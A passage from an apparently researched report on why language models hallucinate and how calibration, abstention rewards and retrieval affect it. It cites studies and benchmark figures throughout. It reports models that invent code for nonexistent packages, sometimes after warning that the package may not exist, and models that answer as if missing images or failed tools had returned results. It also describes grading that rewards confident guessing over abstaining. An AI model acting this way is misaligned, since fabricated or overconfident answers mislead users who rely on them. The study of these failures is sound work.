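The 2025 results contain an example of this problem. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained far more often than GPT-5 but also knew far less. Its hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, yet the answers it gave were no more likely to be correct. Of the answers that were fully right or fully wrong, 42% of Haiku's were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

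The hallucination rate can also differ between versions of the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model a rate of 15% on the older version, but its rate on the new one is 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Correcting faulty questions may have helped Argon, since right answers can be counted as hallucinations when the answer key is wrong. It is unclear why GPT-6 Astra did not benefit similarly.

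A score that includes the hallucination rate can fall when a model learns more, even if the model makes no new mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index of model capability, and gives 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model with 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions gets 8 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.5 in total. If it learns one more fact and turns an abstention into a right answer, its hallucination rate rises from 10/20 to 10/19 and its total falls to 10.47.

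### Impossible requests and invented names

Researchers can use impossible programming requests to separate two kinds of gap. Some requests break a known rule of computer science, while others depend on software that does not exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 models with between 6.7 and 671 billion weights on 270 such requests. One is for an exact count of the distinct items in a data stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. Another is for code that uses "dotenv-vault-lite", a plausible name for a JavaScript package that nobody has published.

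Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 94% of a sample of 138. The table shows how often models of different sizes responded with code or claims that had no real basis.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible invented names | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion weights | 84% | 88% | 100% |
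| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. They improved less on invented names, and much of the progress among the large models came from MiniMax-M3. This model, with 428 billion weights, hallucinated on only 31% of requests with invented names. The other four large models averaged about 69%, close to the 71% for medium-sized models. On JavaScript and Rust packages alone, those four averaged about 94%, slightly worse than the medium-sized models.

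The fairest comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which come from the same developer and had similar training. The larger model hallucinated less on theoretical impossibilities (26% versus 30%) but not on invented names (80% versus 79%). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, invented details for all 22 JavaScript and Rust packages.

A likely reason is that textbooks and articles often state the limits of computation, while almost no text states that a particular package does not exist. To recognise an invented name, a model would need to have learned nearly all the real ones or treat unfamiliar names as a warning. When the text contained a clue, such as a misspelling of a real package's name, models responded correctly 86% of the time, but they invented details for 94% of correctly spelled, fictional JavaScript packages.

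The phrasing of the request also mattered. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, compared with 43% of requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared with only one phrasing, so part of this gap may reflect differences between the tasks, but adjusting for the type of task did not change the ranking.

In 19% of the hallucinated responses, the model said that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Another 66% gave no warning. The models wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 responses to similar requests that could be met, so the results do not show a trade-off between refusing too often and too rarely.

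MiniMax-M3 got better results, but on 28 of 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it used all 16,384 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and never answered. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, it still failed to answer five of the 28.

Invented package names are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models often invent. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking each name against the official list of packages. That works better than waiting for larger models, because the list contains the information that a model's weights lack.

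### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. The OpenAI paper that extended the once-seen bound argues that developers have little reason to do this, because most tests give zero points for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer. If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining.

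The researchers imagine two models that know the same facts. One always admits uncertainty and never hallucinates, while the other guesses whenever it is unsure. The guessing model scores higher on every test graded this way. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide, "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

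A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$. A right answer then earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 60% it should abstain, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

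| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Some human exams, including engineering and medical entrance exams in India, use similar penalties. The researchers want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions so that a single model can adapt to every test. Without a stated threshold, which model scores best depends on the size of the penalty, because heavier penalties favor models that guess less. The researchers also want the penalties added to the main tests, such as those for programming, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if guessing still raises scores on the other tests.

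AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but it does not state a threshold. Its net score implies a penalty of 1, and therefore a threshold of 50%. On the older version of the test, this put two very different models almost level. Gemini 4 Argon got 50% of the questions right and about 7.5% wrong, while GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and about 19% wrong. Applying other penalties to the same answers gives these scores:

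| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 | 42 | 44 |
| 3 | 28 | 6 |

(Rounding explains the one-point difference from GPT-6 Astra's published net score of 43.) Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. GPT-6 Astra might also have abstained more if the instructions had stated a penalty of 3.

The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not that the tests cause models to guess. They would do so only if developers selected models by their test scores or used the same grading in training. All the leading developers compete on similar leaderboards, yet hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, so other choices must matter too. Guessing also isn't always harmful. Jackson and colleagues note that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work, since a programmer can run it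 and see.

A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but it will actually lose an average of 0.6.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining gives a model a reason to assign accurate probabilities. For each token, the training algorithm penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that A is the right answer to 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions that the model cannot tell apart, and B is right for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, its average penalty is

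$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The expected log loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. At $q = 0.99$ it is 1.39, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward instead pushes the model towards always choosing A, although A is right only 70% of the time. If the model chooses A with probability $q$, its average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest when $q = 1$. The model's token probabilities then no longer match how likely each answer is to be right.

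OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports the model's calibration on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model's expected calibration error was 0.007, which is nearly perfect. After post-training it was 0.074, about ten times as high.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found related results a year earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights and found that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The models predicted this well on familiar kinds of question, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds.

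Models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human preferences looked overconfident in the Anthropic study, but dividing their internal scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities removed most of the problem. With two possible answers, this lowers a probability of 97% to about 80%. Post-training had mostly exaggerated the models' probabilities. If it had erased the difference between likely and unlikely answers, the correction would not have worked.

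Both studies are old and measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which may not match the confidence a model states in words. More recent evidence on stated confidence is mixed, as the ConfidenceBench results showed. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 79% of its answers right and Gemini 4 Argon about 96%, although both are told to answer only if confident. Opus 5.5 may be overconfident, or it may answer at a lower level of confidence.

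Right-or-wrong rewards are common in training models that reason at length, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao found that such training could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80% on mathematics problems they had altered to have no answer. A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for pointing out that a problem has no solution.

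### Rewarding calibration or abstention

As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know". This restored much of the model's lost tendency to abstain, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The method may help less with missing facts, because a question about an unfamiliar name doesn't contain a flaw that careful reasoning can find, as an altered mathematics problem does.

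Another approach rewards accurate statements of confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward was

$$y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer, so the model earns most by stating its true chance $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is then

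$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules would undermine this second incentive. If the penalty were logarithmic, as in pretraining, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would score −0.3 on average, even if the model stated its confidence as exactly 20%. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would score 0.

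Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each type of reward on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of those passages.

| Reward | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Right or wrong, minus the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, as expected from a model that states nearly 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier score to the reward removed almost all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement was smaller on kinds of questions the model was not trained on, so a developer cannot assume that calibration in one field will carry over to another. The model still answers every question, so the user or the software around the model must decide which answers are too uncertain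 to use.

Directly rewarding abstention leaves that decision to the model. *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On four sets of factual questions, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with a right-or-wrong reward. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. A model that starts out mostly wrong on some type of question may therefore learn to abstain on that type before it has had much chance to improve.

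Abstaining also reduces the number of right answers, even when a model estimates its chances perfectly. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. Under right-or-wrong grading, it answers all 100 and gets 69 right and 31 wrong. Under a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it answers only the first 60 and gets 57 right and 3 wrong. It gives 28 fewer wrong answers but also 12 fewer right ones, so its score would fall 12 percentage points on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

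The loss can be smaller when most of the guesses were poor. When OpenAI announced its paper on hallucination in 2025, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one, and its accuracy fell by only two points. It had become much better at declining questions it would have got wrong, but the answers it did give were still unreliable. It attempted 48% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong.

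## Documents that lack the answer, mislead or contradict each other

The models in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison had to answer from memory. With retrieval, which usually makes answers more accurate, they could have looked up many of the facts they lacked. But a search can return documents that lack the answer, give a false one or contradict each other, and a model may answer confidently anyway. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with search results, in which one in nine claims had no support in the sources cited.

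### What makes a context sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context $C$ sufficient for a question $Q$ if it has enough information for a definite answer, meaning that some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. The answer has to be of the right kind, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a location.

Suppose a user asks where Bob was born, and the true answer is New York. The first two contexts below are adapted from examples in the paper.

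| Context | Relevant | Sufficient | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's mother was born in New York. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bob's mother is Alice. All of Alice's children were born in New York. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob was born in Chicago. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trains from Paris to Marseille run daily. | No | No | Yes |

A system that searches for relevant text might rank the first context highly because it mentions both Bob and a birthplace. A model that answered "New York" from that context could be right only by luck.

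Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. From "Ali lives in Paris" alone, a reader can't tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the reader can tell that the country is France. Contradictory passages also make a context insufficient, unless something else in it helps the reader choose between them.

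A sufficient context can be false, as the third one is. The definition allows this so that a program can check whether a context is sufficient before anyone knows the right answer. When Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for this check, its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

### Retrieval makes models abstain less

Joren and colleagues used these labels to study how models from 2024 behaved with each kind of context. They took about 1,450 questions from three standard tests. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time, while HotpotQA and Musique include questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. Even in these tests, the documents often lacked the answer, and on Musique 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

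Retrieval raised the overall share of right answers, but it also made the models abstain less.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because documents let a model answer questions it would otherwise have to decline. But the models also answered many questions that the documents didn't answer, and often got them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than the other two in such cases and gave fewer right answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents, though it must have known some of the answers. It may have taken the instructions to mean that it should answer only from a source.

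Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all makes a model more confident and so less likely to abstain, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

Wrong answers were also common when the context was sufficient, and in most cases the models answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Sometimes a model had all the facts but failed to combine them or made an arithmetic mistake. In other cases the document differed from the answer key, so a model that followed the document was marked wrong. Better search alone would not remove these errors.

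Even with insufficient context, the models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to what the models had learned in training. But many remained after the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without documents, and they found several other reasons for these.

Some questions are easy to guess. A yes-or-no question can be guessed correctly half the time, and a question about which of two bands has more members is not much harder. An insufficient document can also supply one missing step. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The document described this as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse but did not connect the two, though a model could infer the connection from the title. Other documents helped by clarifying an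 ambiguous question, and a few of the "insufficient" labels were wrong.

Incomplete documents can therefore be useful, as the partial solutions were in the mathematics test by Kim, Kim and Thorne. A model that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would lose the right answers it would otherwise have given. If half of all questions had insufficient context, it would lose between 18 and 31 right answers per 100 questions, though the exact figures may differ for current models.

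### Unhelpful passages can raise confidence

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether added text by itself makes models more confident. They studied four open models with seven or eight billion weights, two of which reason at length before answering. In the first test, the models received the top three Wikipedia passages from an ordinary search and stated their confidence in each answer. Calibration was very poor, with average expected calibration error ranging from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and the search method.

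Ordinary search results mix good and bad passages, so this test could not show which ones caused the trouble. Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they gave a model either one correct passage or the same passage with two others, in random order. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages, which were of three types. Irrelevant passages had nothing to do with the question, related passages dealt with the same people or subject but did not contain the answer, and false passages supported a wrong answer.

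They report this test for two of the models on two sets of questions. The last two columns show how much worse confidence became at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Passages added to the correct one | Average confidence | Fall in AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | Fall in AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two irrelevant | Rose | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Two related | Rose | 4.6% | 10.7% |
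| Two false | About level | 9.1% | 16.1% |

The models' confidence and expected calibration error both rose when they were given irrelevant or related passages, even though neither kind gave them new reason to believe their answers. The irrelevant passages, which an ideal reasoner would have ignored, lowered AUROC more than the related ones did.

False passages caused the largest increase in expected calibration error, 31.6% for the Llama model and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model. Since average confidence hardly changed, the larger error implies that accuracy fell. A user could not have told from the models' confidence that the sources disagreed.

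Liu and colleagues conclude that the larger amount of text makes the models falsely certain. The results for irrelevant passages fit that conclusion, but those prompts were also about three times as long, and length can have effects of its own. The controlled test can't separate these two explanations.

In the experiment by Kim, Kim and Thorne, an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's confidence when it was the only evidence. This is compatible with the NOVA result, because the irrelevant passage there came with a correct one, so the model already had an answer that it could become more confident in.

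The results for contradictions also differ. Contradicting sentences barely affected GPT-4o in the earlier study, while false passages did serious harm in this one. GPT-4o is more capable than these small models, and the false passages outnumbered the correct one two to one. Such a majority could mislead even a rational reader. In the earlier example of an 80% reliable document that names A, two more independent ones naming B would take the reader from 86% sure of A to 73% sure of B. If A is right, the reader would switch to the wrong answer, but with less confidence because the documents disagree.

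Other evidence is more favourable to retrieval. The science results of Kim, Kim and Thorne suggest that retrieval can improve calibration when it finds the right document and little else. Unhelpful passages do not always lower accuracy, and Cuconasu and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that adding random passages can even improve it. That finding is compatible with the NOVA results, because a model's confidence can rise by more than its accuracy.

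### When the only available source is wrong

The NOVA experiment always included a correct passage alongside the false ones. On the web, sometimes only misleading sites cover a topic. Researchers call such topics data voids. Documents retrieved on one of these topics can contain enough information to answer a question and agree with each other, but still be false.

GDI, an organisation that studies online disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about data voids, which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Claude repeated contested or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71%. The answers often presented the claims with no sign that anyone disputed them. GDI deliberately chose data voids, so the rates do not apply to ordinary news questions.

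A careful reader would treat the lack of other coverage as a reason for doubt. This is difficult for a model, because its context contains the pages the search found but no record of the news organisations that didn't report the story. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites for search tools to exclude. This could work for known sources, but new sites would get through until someone added them.

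People can also create a data void on purpose. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes how researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though most of the other topics the researchers tried did not catch on. AI search tools may readily cite a new concept because no other page contradicts it.

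### Near-duplicate records

A document can be accurate but answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Companies and governments keep many records that look almost the same, such as annual accounts, revised contracts and quarterly filings. A model may take the right kind of figure from the wrong year or company.

Seekr, an AI company, tested two open models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, gives these accuracy figures:

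| Documents in the context | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all the statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The first two rows both describe sufficient contexts. When statements from other years were added, Llama gave eight fewer right answers and Qwen four fewer. With only 80 questions, a drop of four could easily be chance, but both models got worse. Seekr also traced which document had shaped each answer and found models relying on a similar statement even when they had the right one.

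The much lower figures in the last row cover only the questions the models answered. They are lower mostly because the search picked the wrong record. For a company with many similar files, improving the search would therefore help much more than improving how the model reads.

Current models make related mistakes. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, a number that appears in a filing but is the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

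Zhu and colleagues check separately whether a model has copied or calculated a number correctly and whether the number refers to what the model claims. A claim that passes only the first check attributes a correct number to the wrong account. The table shows these claims as a share of all the claims that the researchers could score.

| Type of filing | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
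|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Investment managers' shareholdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| All | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

The models rarely miscopied a number, and between 95% and 99% of their claims passed the first check. Most of the claims that failed at least one check had this type of error instead, which a reader would miss by only looking for the number in the cited filing.

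Questions about group totals were the hardest. More than half of each model's claims about these totals gave a figure that was correct for a different account, and half of those errors gave one firm's holding as the total for the group. Only nine groups had usable filings, so the error rates are uncertain. They may also be too low, because a financial analyst reviewed 14 of the group claims that the automatic scorer had accepted and judged 11 of them wrong.

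Insufficient context explains part of the problem. Each model could run up to six searches, each returning five passages. When the researchers ran six standard searches per question, they found everything needed for only 57% of the questions. A model that finds one firm's filing but misses the others has a relevant, true and precise number that does not answer the question. It should report the gap. Claude and GPT-6 Astra did this more often than DeepSeek, declining to give about 17% of the requested figures compared with DeepSeek's 3%.

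### Missing images and broken tools

Sometimes the document is missing from the context altogether, for example because a user's image failed to upload or a search tool returned an error. Any specific answer that depends on the missing material is then a fabrication, unless the model knows the fact from training.

OpenAI tests for this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It also gives models questions that require browsing and makes every call to the browsing tool fail. The system card, a report published with GPT-5, compares that model with the earlier reasoning model o3. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds results for the next two versions. The table shows how often each model responded as if nothing were missing.

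| Model | Missing image | Broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% |

The drop between o3 and GPT-5 followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some tasks, OpenAI had disabled a tool or made it return error codes, and in others it had removed an important part of the user's request.

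The missing-image rate then rose again. The table's figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from prompts that let the model choose the form of its reply. Other prompts had strict rules, such as "Only output an integer", which leaves no room to say that the image is missing. With these prompts, the rate was 34% for GPT-5.1 but 89% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over abstaining.

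This explains only part of the change, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 without strict rules. The GPT-5 result does not separate prompts with strict rules from those without, so it is not exactly comparable with the later ones. Results with the broken browsing tool stayed about the same, so the models had not become worse at handling missing material in general. Evidently, a model that learns to report one kind of missing material may not report another.

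Subtler gaps are harder to notice than a missing image. On AbstentionBench, a test with questions that are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This was a much smaller improvement than on missing images.

### Deciding when to answer

One remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate program that decides whether to show the model's answer. Joren and colleagues built one that combines the model's own confidence with a smaller model's label for whether the context is sufficient. A simple statistical model uses these two signals to estimate how likely the answer is to be a hallucination, and the program withholds the answer if the estimate is above a chosen limit.

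The program can still show an answer when the context is insufficient if the model's confidence is high enough, which avoids the losses of a rule that always abstains in such cases. The operator can set a strict limit for medical questions and a looser one for brainstorming.

Joren and colleagues compared this method with using confidence alone, keeping the share of questions answered the same. Adding the label increased the share of those answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions, and over 10% for Gemma 2 27B when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right.

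On Musique, the label did not help Gemma, which got only 18.4% of the questions right, so most of its answers were wrong whether or not the context was sufficient. The labelling method may also work poorly on questions that combine several facts. The smaller model processes the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient only if one piece is sufficient by itself, so it can miss an answer that depends on facts in two pieces.

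The researchers also tried fine-tuning models with "I don't know" as the answer to some training questions. These models gave more right answers in many cases, but they still hallucinated more often than they abstained. For one small model, Mistral 3, fine-tuning could lead to more abstentions but fewer right answers, much as it did for the Trust-Align models.

### Training models to handle unhelpful documents

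NOVA is also the name of a training method. Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for how a model should treat retrieved passages:

- If passages contradict each other, the model should fall back on what it learned in training.
- If some passages are irrelevant, it should answer as if they were not there.
- If no passage helps, it should again rely on its training and state the confidence it would have had without documents.

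The model generated its own training examples. Several times per question, it judged each passage, judged the set as a whole, and then gave an answer and a confidence. The training set included only responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, and of these, only the one with the best Brier score for each question. The model was then fine-tuned on the roughly 2,000 examples that remained, so that it judges the passages itself before it answers.

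These are averages over the four models and four sets of questions, calculated from the paper's results:

| Method | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| The three rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The third method used the same answers and confidence figures as NOVA but left out the judgments about passages. It did not help on average, which suggests that the models benefited from learning to assess the passages rather than from copying suitable confidence levels. NOVA also lowered the average error from 0.49 to 0.30 on passages from a real search system. Accuracy stayed level or improved for three of the four models.

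An error of 0.30 is still large by a standard Liu and colleagues cite, which treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. The rule for contradictions also has a drawback. Developers often use retrieval to supply facts newer than the model's training, and if one passage gives this year's figure and another gives last year's, a model that falls back on its training discards the newer one. A better rule would have the model compare the dates and reliability of the sources.

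Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to trust its documents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, combine a reward for calibration with a reward for abstaining that depends on the question. For each training question, the model receives five retrieved passages and responds several times. An answer earns

$$2y - 1 - \tfrac12 (c-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.3 earns about −1.05, while one with a confidence of 0.9 earns about −1.41.

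An abstention earns $q - \tfrac12$, where $q$ is the probability that the model would answer the question correctly less than half the time, estimated from the answers in its other attempts. If four of five answers were wrong, $q$ is 0.89 and an abstention earns 0.39. If four of the five were right, $q$ is 0.11 and an abstention earns −0.39. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, and loses reward for abstaining on questions it usually gets right. TruthRL, by contrast, gives every abstention a reward of zero.

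Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two small models and three sets of questions, with the same passages for every method. Their scores imply these average shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions only | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
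| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions only | 39.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, right-or-wrong reward | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about grading. CalibraRL produced the fewest wrong answers. For Qwen, it produced fewer wrong answers than TruthRL and slightly more right ones. For Llama, it produced about six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than TruthRL but also about six fewer right ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

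CalibraRL lowered average expected calibration error from 0.35 in the original models to 0.24, a reduction of 30.8%. The measure covers only the questions a model answers, so part of the improvement may come from declining hard questions, which raises accuracy on the rest, rather than from more accurate confidence.

The training carried over unevenly to new kinds of questions. After training on trivia questions from TriviaQA, Llama gave 9.7 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. On HotpotQA, where it had to combine facts from several documents, it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

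## What the length of the input does by itself

The NOVA experiment could not show whether irrelevant passages raised the models' confidence through their content or by making the prompts longer. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers have to add text that is not misleading.

The question matters more as models accept longer inputs. Several current models accept a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, so a user can paste in an entire archive instead of selecting the relevant pages. If length did no harm, cost would be the only reason to select them.

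### Blank space between the evidence and the question

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, started with short problems that models usually solve. They split each problem into the evidence needed to answer it and the question itself, then put filler between the two. In the simplest task, the evidence is a list of the values of 50 variables, and the model has to add three of them. The other tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and programming.

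A model might fail because it can no longer find the evidence. To check this, Du and colleagues ran a separate test in which the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and they counted any mistake as a failure. With essays by Paul Graham as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly at 30,000 tokens, as many as without filler, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On the sums, its accuracy had already fallen 59 points from 96% at about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score had fallen by only 8 points. Du and colleagues report falls of 13.9% to 85% despite perfect retrieval, depending on the model and the task.

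Essays can distract a model, so the researchers next used blank spaces as filler. In one example, the model is given $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$, and has to find $x_3$. Without filler, it answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it works out that $x_2$ is 100, then writes that it does not have the value of $x_2$ and cannot answer. Spaces generally lowered accuracy less than essays did, but at 30,000 tokens they still lowered it by at least 7% on every task, and by 48% for Llama on the sums.

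The evidence in these tests was far from the question, and that distance might itself cause errors. The researchers therefore moved the spaces to before the evidence, which then came right before the question. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.

The last test masked the filler so that the model's attention layers skipped it. The only difference from the short problem was then that the evidence and the question were up to 30,000 positions apart.

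| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

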